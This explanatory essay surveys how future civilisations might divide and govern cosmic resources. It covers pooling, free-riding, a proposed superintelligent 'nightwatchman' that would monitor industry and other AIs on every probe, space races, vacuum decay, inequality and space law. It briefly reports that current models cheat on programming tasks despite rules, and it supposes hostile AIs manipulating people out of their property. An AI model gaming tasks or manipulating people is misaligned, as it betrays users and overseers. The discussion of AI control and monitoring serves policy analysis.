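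If two people each own a galaxy and agree to use both in ways that serve both their values, each can at most double what they achieve. With a hundred owners the limit is a hundredfold, but someone would have to find a way of life that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Distant owners also can't quickly tell whether their trading partners are cheating. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth creates blissful minds for Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, while Andy runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep creating minds for him for 2 million years before he finds out.

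### How small contributions can outweigh private spending

When many people already have the same aim, they can pool their shares without searching for a compromise. A *moral public good* is something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may care too little to provide it alone, but they could all prefer a world in which everyone contributed.

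Forethought imagines a million people who each own one distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of self-simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, so, acting separately, they all choose the simulations. If everyone switched, each person would give up one galaxy worth 1,000 units to them and gain a million worth one unit each, making everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

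The gain depends on how many people own the galaxies. If fewer people owned the same million galaxies in equal shares, each would have more to give up, but the pool would be no larger.

| Equal owners | Value to each of spending alone | Value to each of pooling everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 50,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

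With these values, anyone who owns more than a thousandth of the stock does better alone, so a free market in shares could destroy the pool. A thousandth of the reachable universe is 20 million galaxies, which would cost $500 billion at the top of the estimated price range and $5 billion at the bottom. If people valued their private aims a million times as much as the shared one, an owner would need just 20,000 galaxies to do better alone, which could cost as little as $5 million.

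Forethought considers it quite plausible that people value their private aims a few thousand or a few million times as much as a shared one, and somewhat plausible that they value them a few billion times as much. In its larger model, 10 billion people value their private aims 5 billion times as much as the shared one, so pooling is worthwhile for them only if at least 5 billion take part. If all 10 billion do, each dollar a person contributes brings $10 billion to the shared aim, because everyone else contributes a dollar too.

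### Why contributors defect

A contributor to the pool of a million galaxies could do slightly better by leaving it. If the other 999,999 people contribute and one person uses their galaxy for self-simulations, that person ends up with 1,000,999 units of value instead of 1,000,000. The gain is only 0.1%, but everyone has the same reason to leave, and if they all do, each ends up with only 1,000 units.

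Forethought had expected superintelligent AI to make voluntary contracts work, but came to think that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. Suppose a contract took effect only if all million people signed. Each signature would be essential, and anyone who refused would lose almost everything the pool offered. But a single person who didn't care about the shared aim could block the agreement. If the contract required only 900,000 signatures, people would hope to be among the 100,000 who stayed out. Exempting those who truly didn't share the aim would reward people for pretending not to. Advanced technology could even make free-riding worse, since people might alter their own minds so that they really did stop caring about the aim.

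Social pressure works best in groups of hundreds or thousands. In the example, a group of a few hundred would be too small to gain anything from pooling. Norms can also end up promoting the wrong aim or leading to overly harsh punishment, and they are hard to renegotiate.

Forethought therefore favours wide ownership combined with taxes to pay for shared aims that people vote for. It warns against a future of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute. Such taxes conflict with Nozick's ban on compulsory redistribution between communities. Forethought suggests that the guardian AIs on its probes might collect them, perhaps for scientific research or defence against aliens. The AIs could tolerate a few evaders, it argues, because unpaid taxes don't threaten the universe.

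A tax would also apply to communities that don't share the majority's aim. In the example, supporters would vote to put every galaxy into the pool, so a community that valued only its own way of life would lose everything. If the common rules capped the tax at half of each share, supporters would still be about 500 times better off than without a pool, and dissenting communities would keep half their shares. The cap seems worthwhile for supporters if they need the dissenters to accept the order in the first place.

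Another way around free-riding relies on *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The idea is that a big enough universe or multiverse would contain huge numbers of beings who reason much as we do. Someone who decides to fund the shared aim gets evidence that these beings will fund it too, even though neither side can affect the other. On this reasoning, nobody can expect to defect while similar minds cooperate, and even one person who owned every galaxy would have a reason to contribute. But this works only for people who accept that such evidence should guide their choices, which decision theorists dispute.

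The gains from pooling also depend on how people's spending responds to price. Forethought notes that people today often act as if they give each aim a fixed fraction of their budget. Someone who always gives 5% to shared aims would still give 5% if each dollar were matched a billion times over, so coordination would not get any more galaxies devoted to those aims. Under some other plausible preferences, spreading wealth more widely would reduce spending on shared aims. People could also agree to pool their shares for something worthless.

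Where pooling is worthwhile, a tax to fund it would be easier to pass before trading begins. At that point, nearly everyone owns too little to do better alone, so nearly everyone who cares about the shared aim has a reason to vote for the tax. After a few centuries of sales, the largest owners would have a reason to block it. The communities could agree on the tax first and attach it to the galaxies, so that anyone who bought a share would also take on its contribution to the pool.

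## Upholding boundaries across interstellar distances

A title to a distant galaxy, or a tax on it, means little unless someone there can enforce it. Light from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to reach Earth. If a community seized someone else's part of Andromeda today, the owner on Earth would find out in 2.5 million years, and a force travelling at almost the speed of light would take another 2.5 million to get there. By then, the thieves would have had five million years to use the stars and fortify whatever was left. Anyone who discounts the future by even 0.001% a year would give almost no weight to a penalty that far off.

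Communities in nearby galaxies could respond sooner, but Forethought expects each of them to stay out of the conflict and strengthen its own defences. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the length of a voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light travels a quarter of a light year in that time, and the nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away. An enforcing AI based near the Sun could govern the solar system, where signals take hours, but not even the nearest star system.

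Potential victims might deter some attacks themselves. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations around different stars, argues that no attacker could be sure of destroying everyone, because remote habitats or ships already under way might survive to strike back. This gives some protection to settled systems, but none to an empty galaxy whose owner has never sent anyone there. The paper also argues that civilisations so far apart probably could not verify each other's promises without a physical visit.

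### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought proposed requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", so that an enforcer is in place before anyone needs it. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people from force, theft and broken contracts. Each settled star system would, in effect, have its own copy of the AI. All the copies would enforce a short universal code against seizing property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering, and would leave everything else to the residents.

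To enforce the code, a nightwatchman would have to be stronger than everyone else in its system combined. That should be easy at first, since it would arrive with the first machines. To stay ahead, it would monitor industrial growth and check every new superintelligent AI to ensure that it either shared the nightwatchman's aims or could not interfere. It would also audit how people used computing power, perhaps through a trusted delegate.

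Every probe leaving a settled system would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. If the first probe carries one and every copy enforces this rule, every later settlement will have one too. The nightwatchman would also stop probes that were heading for other people's stars or that broke limits on racing. A single unguarded launch could undermine the system, because the resulting colony could send out more unguarded probes. A nightwatchman sent after the first unguarded probe might never catch up, or might arrive when the colony was already too strong to stop. Forethought would exempt very slow probes and those that cannot copy themselves, because they don't pose this threat.

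The nightwatchmen could also enforce contracts over long distances. If Earl and Andy made them guarantors of their trade, the nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers, which Earl cannot do from Earth, and make Andy comply at once. If the nightwatchmen collected taxes for shared aims, they would have to spend much of the revenue locally, because a galaxy's energy is of little use to anyone millions of light years away.

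If people voted for a new prohibition, or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would receive a message updating the rules and act on it. An update sent millions of years from now could still reach almost every settlement, though some settlers might have lived under the old rules for millions of years before it arrived. Voting is harder because settlers in most galaxies could never get a ballot back to Earth. They would either live under laws made by others or need their own authorities to update the rules.

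### The race to arrive first

The limits on racing are there to prevent a contest that Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, set out in a mathematical model. He assumed that nobody could enforce ownership of an empty star system, so the first to land would keep it. A colony grows there for a while, then spends its resources launching "seeds" towards other stars. If it has resources *R*, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the colony can expect to found

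*G* = *R* ÷ (*C* × *A*)

new colonies.

Suppose a colony launches a million seeds and one in a thousand survives a flight of ten light years, so it founds a thousand new colonies. If the danger per light year is constant, only one seed in a million survives twenty light years, so a colony that aims twice as far founds just one. But its descendants stop to rebuild half as often, so they pull ahead of everyone else's. Hanson showed that the pressure to aim farther stops only when no line of colonies can go any faster without dying out. At that point *G* equals one, meaning that an average of one seed per colony succeeds.

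Settlers at the frontier would therefore care mainly about staying there, and those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Hanson's later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. A nightwatchman in every star system would be a very strong form of coordination.

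### How much a race would waste

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources racers would burn, and the fraction could be tiny. If they used all of a star's light for a thousand years, they would consume only one ten-millionth of its output over a ten-billion-year lifetime. To cause serious waste, they would need a way to turn most of a star's mass into energy quickly.

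Extra speed also brings diminishing returns. A kilogram moving at 99.9% of the speed of light has 3.5 times as much kinetic energy as one moving at 99%, but it reaches Andromeda only about 23,000 years sooner, a saving of 0.9%. That lead is still easily enough to win when the first to land gets everything. Racers could also keep putting resources into more probes after extra speed had stopped being worth the energy.

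In a simple model, two communities each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they will split in proportion to how much of their resources each burns in the attempt. In equilibrium, each burns half of what it owns, and they split the second galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had burned anything. This wastes a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources. Ten communities with equal shares would burn nine-tenths of the first galaxy.

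Suppose settlers race for 20 billion galaxies, all within a single flight of home. They would burn everything they owned, but the loss would be only one galaxy in 20 billion. The waste becomes enormous only if settlers burn each new galaxy to reach the next, so it depends heavily on the number of stops. Hanson assumed many short flights. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs very few stops, because the probes fly straight from the solar system to each galaxy and then, as *Relativistic Colonization* explains, send copies to every star in it. This leaves few generations in which competition could favour the most wasteful settlers. But *Space races* cautions that the plan was not designed for speed, and that competing settlers might choose differently.

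Settlers with better aims might keep up even in a long race. A 2012 reply to Hanson's argument imagines people who want to create happy lives competing with "locusts", who want only to expand. The first group could race just as hard until it reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. Its probes would need to carry a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion, or about four days over 10 billion light years. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact, and nobody would have a reason to burn the last galaxies' resources, because there would be nowhere further to go.

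In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident. He separates two problems. In the first, all the racers want resources for something else, so they would all prefer a slower race and could agree to one. The second involves locusts, who enjoy burning resources for its own sake, so nobody can offer them a deal. They would also burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster, while people who wanted to live in that galaxy would have to either fall behind or destroy it.

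If defence is easier than attack, the locusts could at least not take galaxies that others already held. An attacker has to send everything across enormous distances, while the first to arrive can draw on the local star and may need only a small part of its energy for protection. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defence perhaps an 80% chance of having the advantage, and guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how sure people are about space warfare. For example, the most efficient structures around a star might be too large to dodge incoming fire, which would make them hard to defend.

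Even a 20% loss would be equivalent to four billion galaxies. Strong defences would also protect a community that had landed in someone else's galaxy, so the case for stopping unlicensed probes before launch is stronger if defence is easy, regardless of how much the race itself would waste.

### Disasters that no border would stop

One system could also destroy the others without invading them. Physicists have not ruled out *vacuum decay*, in which empty space drops into a more stable state and a bubble of altered physics spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything in its way. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it on purpose. Settling more stars gives more people the opportunity to trigger it. If 100 billion systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a disaster in a given century, the expected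 number would be 100 per century.

In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Jordan Stone estimates a 20% to 70% chance, depending on the day, that dangers of this kind are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation. He considers several ways to contain them. One is to cap each community's resources below what it would need to cause a disaster, and to give an enforcer enough to stop anyone who exceeds the cap. A low cap would override the division of resources, because people who had lawfully bought thousands of galaxies would be over it. Communities could instead police the cap together, but among billions of them, some would probably ignore it and combine their resources.

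Stone also describes monitors built into every settlement's infrastructure, which would alert others to anything relevant to the danger and delete everything else they saw. These would be far less intrusive than a nightwatchman. But if a monitor can only call for help, and help is thousands of light years away, the problem of delay returns.

### The price of a permanent guard

Forethought acknowledges that the surveillance would probably have to be extensive. A nightwatchman must detect superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable it, which could mean monitoring every large industrial plant in its system. Some people would consider their future worse under such surveillance, however the nightwatchman used the information. The code could set different levels of scrutiny, with the strictest checks on experiments that might cause vacuum decay.

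A design flaw shared by the nightwatchmen could be catastrophic, since they would be able to overpower every settlement. Forethought wants them to be reliable enough that the expected number of failures across all of space and the whole future is below one. With at least 10²¹ stars in reach, each nightwatchman's lifetime chance of failure would have to be well below one in 10²¹. Four independent safeguards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, would achieve this, but a bug shared by all four would make them fail together.

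Using different designs reduces some dangers and increases others. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every system is unprotected. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the systems, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10%. Ten designs are still better if the flaw lets thieves take some galaxies, because most owners would be safe. But if the flaw lets someone trigger vacuum decay, a single flawed design could endanger everybody within reach of the bubble.

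The third drawback is lock-in. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress for billions of years, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would encourage people to evade or rewrite it. Even the simplest-sounding rules are unfinished. According to the space supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*, advanced AI may have to work out exactly what the plan's bans on torture and slavery cover. Forethought would therefore delay the probes until people had reflected carefully on the code and knew more about the physical dangers. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests temporarily banning the settlement or acquisition of space resources, and requiring governments to reauthorise the laws on those resources. Reauthorisation is riskier once probes have left, because a settlement would be unguarded if its nightwatchman's mandate expired before the renewal arrived.

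Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It wouldn't trust any present government with that power, since tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents, but it expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provably limited remits. If they can't, the communities could still keep the ban on launches. Enforcing that ban would require an AI only in the solar system, close enough for people to see what it was doing.

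Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of contact, so that a disaster in one could no longer spread to the rest. Most of the lives ever lived might come after that point, so only a small fraction of people might live under surveillance. But gravity will keep the Milky Way and Andromeda together, and communities within a single galaxy will always be able to reach each other, so their borders would still need guarding. Without a nightwatchman, nothing would stop a community from creating suffering on a vast scale within its own borders.

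## How early wealth and early arrival could fix the shares permanently

An enforcing AI would protect whatever division existed when it began, including a lead that would otherwise have faded. In the past most leads faded, because rich families spent their fortunes and poor countries copied the machines of rich ones. Wealth might stop fading once machines do all the work. The first country to reach the solar system's resources might also keep them forever.

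### Hammers without hands

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think this will probably be true in the future, though it was not in the past. Their argument depends on whether capital, meaning everything productive except labour, still needs workers. So far it has, and a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As the rich accumulated capital, the return on it therefore fell and wages rose, which kept this source of inequality in check. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

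Robots that could do every job would remove this check. Returns would not fall as the robots multiplied, and the owners' share of income would rise towards 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht notes that most studies find firms cannot easily replace workers with capital, but he finds it plausible that AI will change this. The argument also assumes that humans still own the machines, that governments redistribute little, and that no great war destroys the largest fortunes.

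Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Poorer Americans keep much of their wealth in their homes, which are not used in automated production. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

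But people don't all save at the same rate, and some of the best investments are open only to the rich. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. In the earlier example of three communities, the city owned $10 trillion and the federation $20 trillion. Suppose both earn 10% a year, but the city reinvests everything and the federation spends half its earnings. The city's share of their combined wealth grows from a third to 84% after 50 years and 98% after a century. If returns were 100% a year, the city would reach 98% in about 16 years. Dividing the galaxies by wealth could therefore give the city a third of them or nearly all of them, depending on when the division happens.

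Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is combining cheap labour with imported machines. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to people who start rich, save almost everything, take well-judged risks and stop their heirs from spending the money. Patel predicts that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will control "all the galaxies".

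Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep global tax on capital. It would slow growth, and owners could avoid it by building their next factories in another country, in international waters or in space. A tax on land and other natural resources would not drive anything away, but it couldn't raise more than those resources earn, which is now about 5% of world income. That limit matters less for a division of space, because they expect the share to approach 100% once people have filled the available room with solar panels and robot factories. A fund like Steiner's could then redistribute almost everything.

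### Whether today's property would survive

This all assumes that shares in a company bought today will still be worth something after superintelligence arrives. Sceptics attacked that assumption in early 2026. They argued that property is only as safe as the force that protects it, and that the Aztecs' gold did not protect them from the Spanish. An AI with aims of its own would have no reason to respect entries in a human database. Even if it respected contracts, it could talk people into signing everything away. An AI that cared about everyone would also have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

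The reply is that an AI might follow its developer's published rules, for example by serving users, obeying the law and deferring to a board or a government, rather than be hostile or try to reform morality. Money and courts would then survive because nobody had time to replace them, and because the people in charge would mostly be rich. The sceptics answered that today's models cheat on programming tasks despite such rules, and that a chief executive might have the rules rewritten in his own favour.

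A hostile AI would ignore equal shares as readily as unequal ones, so the danger of one is no reason to prefer any particular division rule. An obedient AI would enforce property law, but it would also enforce a new tax. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks it quite likely that voters would tax immortal, idle plutocrats once growth no longer depended on them. He also suspects that the largest gaps might be between generations. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, someone who saved half would soon have $25 million, and people born centuries later would never catch up with those alive today.

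Taxes depend on voters keeping some power after their labour has lost its value. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could still demand a say because many of them could cause great destruction, for example with engineered viruses. A reader commenting on the essay objects that viruses threaten humans more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would see its citizens as a danger to be reduced. The same reader expects AIs to end up owning the capital, since they would know far better than human investors which assets were about to become valuable. The communities could forbid AIs to hold shares, but would then have to decide whether the rule applied to digital minds that were members of a community.

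### A head start in the solar system

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. Once AI can do all kinds of work, a larger economy can build more AI workers, which make it grow faster still. In Forethought's simplest model, output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of the world economy and another with 40%. By the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only 2.5-fold, and the first has 86% of the total. When the first has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

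The model assumes that the blocs neither trade nor copy each other. Copying is the more serious problem, because a rival can take a robot apart and the leading country's companies would want to sell their technology abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest only by making a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Even then, the lead could be temporary, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up.

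Space offers a billionfold gain in energy, which could make a country's economic lead permanent. If a country had 90% of the world economy and took 90% of the solar system, it would still have 90% after its rivals caught up technologically. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of the economy could seize more than 60% of the resources.

In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone gives reasons to think an early lead could fix the shares permanently. He estimates that a self-expanding swarm of solar collectors would be about 80 times larger after four years, so a rival that started then would need $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. Because collectors can shade each other, rivals might also race to lower and lower orbits until the heat became too much for the equipment. Stone gives a 20% chance that the first mover could pass the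 project off as asteroid mining, though not for long.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly the industry doubles. The table assumes that two equally capable countries start a year apart and grow at the same rate until they have used all the sunlight.

| Doubling time | Leader's size when its rival starts | Leader's final share of the sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 times its starting size | 51% |
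| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

A commenter on Stone's essay doubts that there would be a one-year gap, because any country with the technology would know how much it would lose by delaying. That is a good objection for close rivals, but it doesn't apply to a country that lacks the technology. Another commenter thinks rapid growth on Earth might produce a winner before anyone needed to go to space. Stone guesses that competition on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future and competition for the Sun about 30%. He expects the race to other stars to settle almost nothing, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop everyone else from launching.

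### What space law settles

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. No country that has joined the treaty can lawfully declare the asteroid belt its territory. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* says the wording leaves open whether the ban covers private owners as well as states, and whether it covers resources already removed from the ground. Most interpreters used to answer yes to both, because private property normally needs a state to guarantee it. A California Globe review of a book by Rainer Zitelmann argues that the ban does not cover private owners, and that nobody will risk billions on an asteroid without secure title.

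The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls space resources the common heritage of mankind. Its members must set up an international system to manage these resources, and one aim of that system is "equitable sharing" of the benefits. O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, stresses that the agreement leaves the system's details to later negotiation. The United States, Russia and China haven't joined, so the agreement doesn't bind the countries most likely to arrive first.

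A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, while stating that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over any celestial body. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that NASA and partner countries launched in 2020, also treat extraction as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty. They provide for "safety zones" where others should avoid disturbing an operation. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, argues that keeping others out violates Article II of the treaty, even for safety. A safety zone around one lunar drill would exclude others from very little, but zones around a vast swarm of collectors could cover all the best orbits near the Sun.

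*3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that each step towards such a swarm already has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe orbits the Sun on solar power, and Japan and the United States have kept asteroid samples with little objection. Filling every useful orbit arguably amounts to appropriation "by means of use", but no court has had to decide the question.

Tepper (2022), in *The Big Bang of Space Governance*, finds that international rule-making for space has largely stagnated since the mid-1970s. A United Nations working group has a mandate from 2022 to 2027 to study the legal framework for space resources. According to The Space Review, its tasks include examining ways to share the benefits. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests adding a clause to an unrelated space law or treaty now, requiring international agreement before anyone leaves the solar system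 or claims resources beyond it. Such a clause might meet little resistance, because hardly anyone yet expects to profit from breaking it.

*Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021) compares first-come, first-served rules with allocation by an international authority, as on the deep seabed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that applies to mine the seabed may have to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The authority then chooses which half to reserve for itself or for developing countries. The company has no reason to hide which half is better, since the authority might choose that half anyway. The same rule could work for asteroids, but only if the strongest countries accepted the authority, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

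### The scramble before a settlement

If people expect their position on some future date to fix their shares forever, they have a strong reason to improve it before then. Trammell and Patel argue that anyone who wants their heirs to own a noticeable part of the future should accumulate capital early, invest in private AI companies and take unusually large risks. They reason that someone who is far behind will probably go bankrupt this way but has no other hope of catching up. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* adds that such people will act carelessly and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The essay cites memes about escaping the "permanent underclass" as an early sign. Memes are weak evidence of how AI companies behave, but the same incentive could plausibly affect them.

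Suppose two equally matched developers are racing to build superintelligence. If one skips its safety tests and the other doesn't, the first has an 80% chance of winning. Each developer that skips its tests also creates a separate 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. The table shows each developer's expected share of resources.

| Division after the race | What the developer does | If its rival tests | If its rival skips the tests |
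|---|---|---|---|
| Winner gets 90%, loser 10% | Tests | 50% | 23% |
| Winner gets 90%, loser 10% | Skips the tests | 67% | 41% |
| Equal shares, whoever wins | Tests | 50% | 45% |
| Equal shares, whoever wins | Skips the tests | 45% | 41% |

When the winner gets 90%, each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip them, and each can expect 41% instead of the 50% it could expect if both tested. With equal shares, both do better by testing, and in this example that remains true as long as the winner gets no more than 58%.

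The numbers apply to developers with linear values. A developer that wanted only comfort would run the tests under either rule. Equal shares would not stop developers from racing for prestige or out of fear of what a rival might do with superintelligence.

### Agreeing before anyone is far ahead

An early agreement to share resources could reduce how much a country gains by winning. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, a leading country should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large stock of resources to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. This holds for a country with satiable values, but one with linear values would value the two options equally and need another reason to agree, such as avoiding a destructive conflict.

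Forethought describes a reason for even the likely winners to worry. If 51 people out of 100 equals formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone invited to join the first bloc should therefore worry about being left out of the next. But this would not deter members who trusted each other because of a shared ideology, or who could use AI to make binding promises never to split. Nor would it deter a single country whose government could prevent any part from breaking away.

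A leader may also abandon its promise once it is ahead. OpenAI originally capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. In December 2024 it announced a plan to change its structure, which Alexander criticised in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. It removed the cap the following year. An agreement between countries would need an enforcer that the leader could not dismiss.

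An early division can be quick and still be unfair. *Carving up the future* recalls that Spain and Portugal agreed by treaty on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them only 15 months after Columbus's return in 1493. They had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus still believed he had reached Asia. The people living in the Americas had no say, and France and England, which weren't parties to the treaty, later ignored it. A quick deal today between the two leading powers, the United States and China, could similarly divide space between them and leave everyone else out.

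Communities may find it easier to agree on what nobody can take than on how to divide everything. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes limiting development to one-eighth of the solar system, and argues for adopting the limit before anyone has an interest in opposing it. An economy growing by 3.5% a year that had used one-eighth of the available resources would need the rest within about 60 years. The limit would leave much less to fight over at first, but the communities would still have to divide the eighth.

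### Temporary rules and delay

People might agree more readily to a rule that expires. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. *How to Make the Future Better* gives the more practical example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. Other countries joined partly because the interim terms, which gave the United States about 61% of the votes, were temporary. The permanent agreements capped each member's share of the votes at 40%.

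The United States could give up votes in Intelsat without dismantling anything, but a temporary rule for space would have to deal with whatever people had built or launched while it was in force. If everyone kept what they held when the rule expired, the communities that were ahead could block renewal and keep their gains. If all further expansion instead had to stop until the parties agreed on new terms, those communities would have a reason to negotiate. The rule should therefore include terms for what happens if the talks fail.

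Delaying the settlement of space would avoid creating most of these holdings, and almost no galaxies would be lost by waiting. The delay could begin only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. But a ban on launches would not stop the city in the earlier example from outgrowing the federation on Earth. If wealth were going to decide the division, a century's delay would help the city more than settling space immediately would. Delay protects those who are behind only if the division will not depend on wealth or power, or if taxes stop the gap from growing in the meantime.

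### Tenths and shells

The staged release in *AI 2040* is a compromise between dividing everything now and dividing nothing. It would release a tenth now, another after a century, another after a millennium and so on. If each date were ten times as far away as the last, the eighth tenth would come after 100 million years, when about 2% of the galaxies would have moved out of reach. The ninth would come after a billion years, when about a fifth would be gone at the present rate of loss, and the tenth after ten billion. The last two waits seem too long, but people could shorten them and still have plenty of time to correct mistakes.

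Dividing resources in stages doesn't make a bad rule fair. If wealth determined the shares in each round, the city would get a third of the first tenth and 98% of the second, and would end up with far more than if the communities had divided everything at the start.

The variant that releases space in shells, each 1,000 light years thick, would start with a sphere of roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. That would leave more than 99.9% of the Milky Way for later. But the Milky Way ends after about 80 shells, and most of the next 2,400 or so, before Andromeda, contain almost no stars. For later rounds, the communities would do better to release known groups of galaxies, so that they never compete over empty space.

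Both plans are attractive because people can correct the rules between rounds, which they could not do after a single, final division. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* concedes that early winners might use their resources to enhance their abilities and win the later rounds too. The essay proposes adjusting those rounds to keep them fair, but does not say how.

### Who would control the later rounds

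Early winners could also take the reserve. A group with a tenth of the Sun's output could power Armstrong and Sandberg's launch, which needs six hours of the Sun's full output, in two and a half days. The remaining nine-tenths would stay in reserve only if the enforcing AI controlled every launch or sent a guardian with each probe.

If the AI prevented this, the winners could still try to change the rules. Suppose votes on each new release depended on how much people already held, and one group had won 60% of the first tenth. It could vote itself the remaining nine tenths and finish with 96% of everything. Giving each person one vote would prevent this, as long as nobody could create voters by copying themselves or buy other people's votes. Another option is to let a randomly chosen group of citizens decide each round, since the winners could not know in advance whom to influence.

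If the communities fixed every rule at the start, they could protect later rounds from capture by the wealthy, but they could not correct the rules, which was the reason for delaying those rounds. They could instead make equal shares the default and allow a different rule only if most of those who held least after the previous round agreed to it. The wealthy could still try to buy that agreement, but they would have to offer something the poorest valued more than an equal share.

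The enforcing AI would also need to be told whose decisions to follow. Under Forethought's plan, a guardian on every probe would accept updates from "legitimate authorities", but the plan doesn't specify how people would choose the rules. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that the first project to build superintelligence may settle such questions by default, because its governing board would probably have the final say over what the AI obeys. A board that belonged to one company or country could then control every later round, even if it won none of them. The essay favors a project run by several countries, or by one country with power widely spread within it.

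How evenly the communities divided the first release would matter more than its size. Even a small first release could let a group that held all of it overpower everyone else, since 1% of the Sun's output is more than 20 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If everyone already had enough to defend themselves, large inequalities in later rounds would be less dangerous.

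## How a mistake in the division rule carries forward

Even if no group captures the later releases, the communities could still divide all of them by a bad rule. A *value error* is a mistake about what matters or who counts that people build into a rule or an AI's aims. For example, a rule that gives digital minds nothing would contain a value error if those minds can suffer and enjoy their lives. Misuse, by contrast, occurs when the rule is sound but a community fills its galaxies with something worthless. Having many owners limits the damage from misuse, but not the damage from an error in the rule that set all their shares.

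### A hundred owners and one rule

Suppose each owner has a 30% chance of wasting its whole share and otherwise uses it perfectly. If one owner holds everything, there is a 30% chance that everything goes to waste. If 100 owners hold equal shares and succeed or fail independently, the expected loss is still 30%. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the loss typically falls from that average, is only

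√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the loss would be between 21% and 39%.

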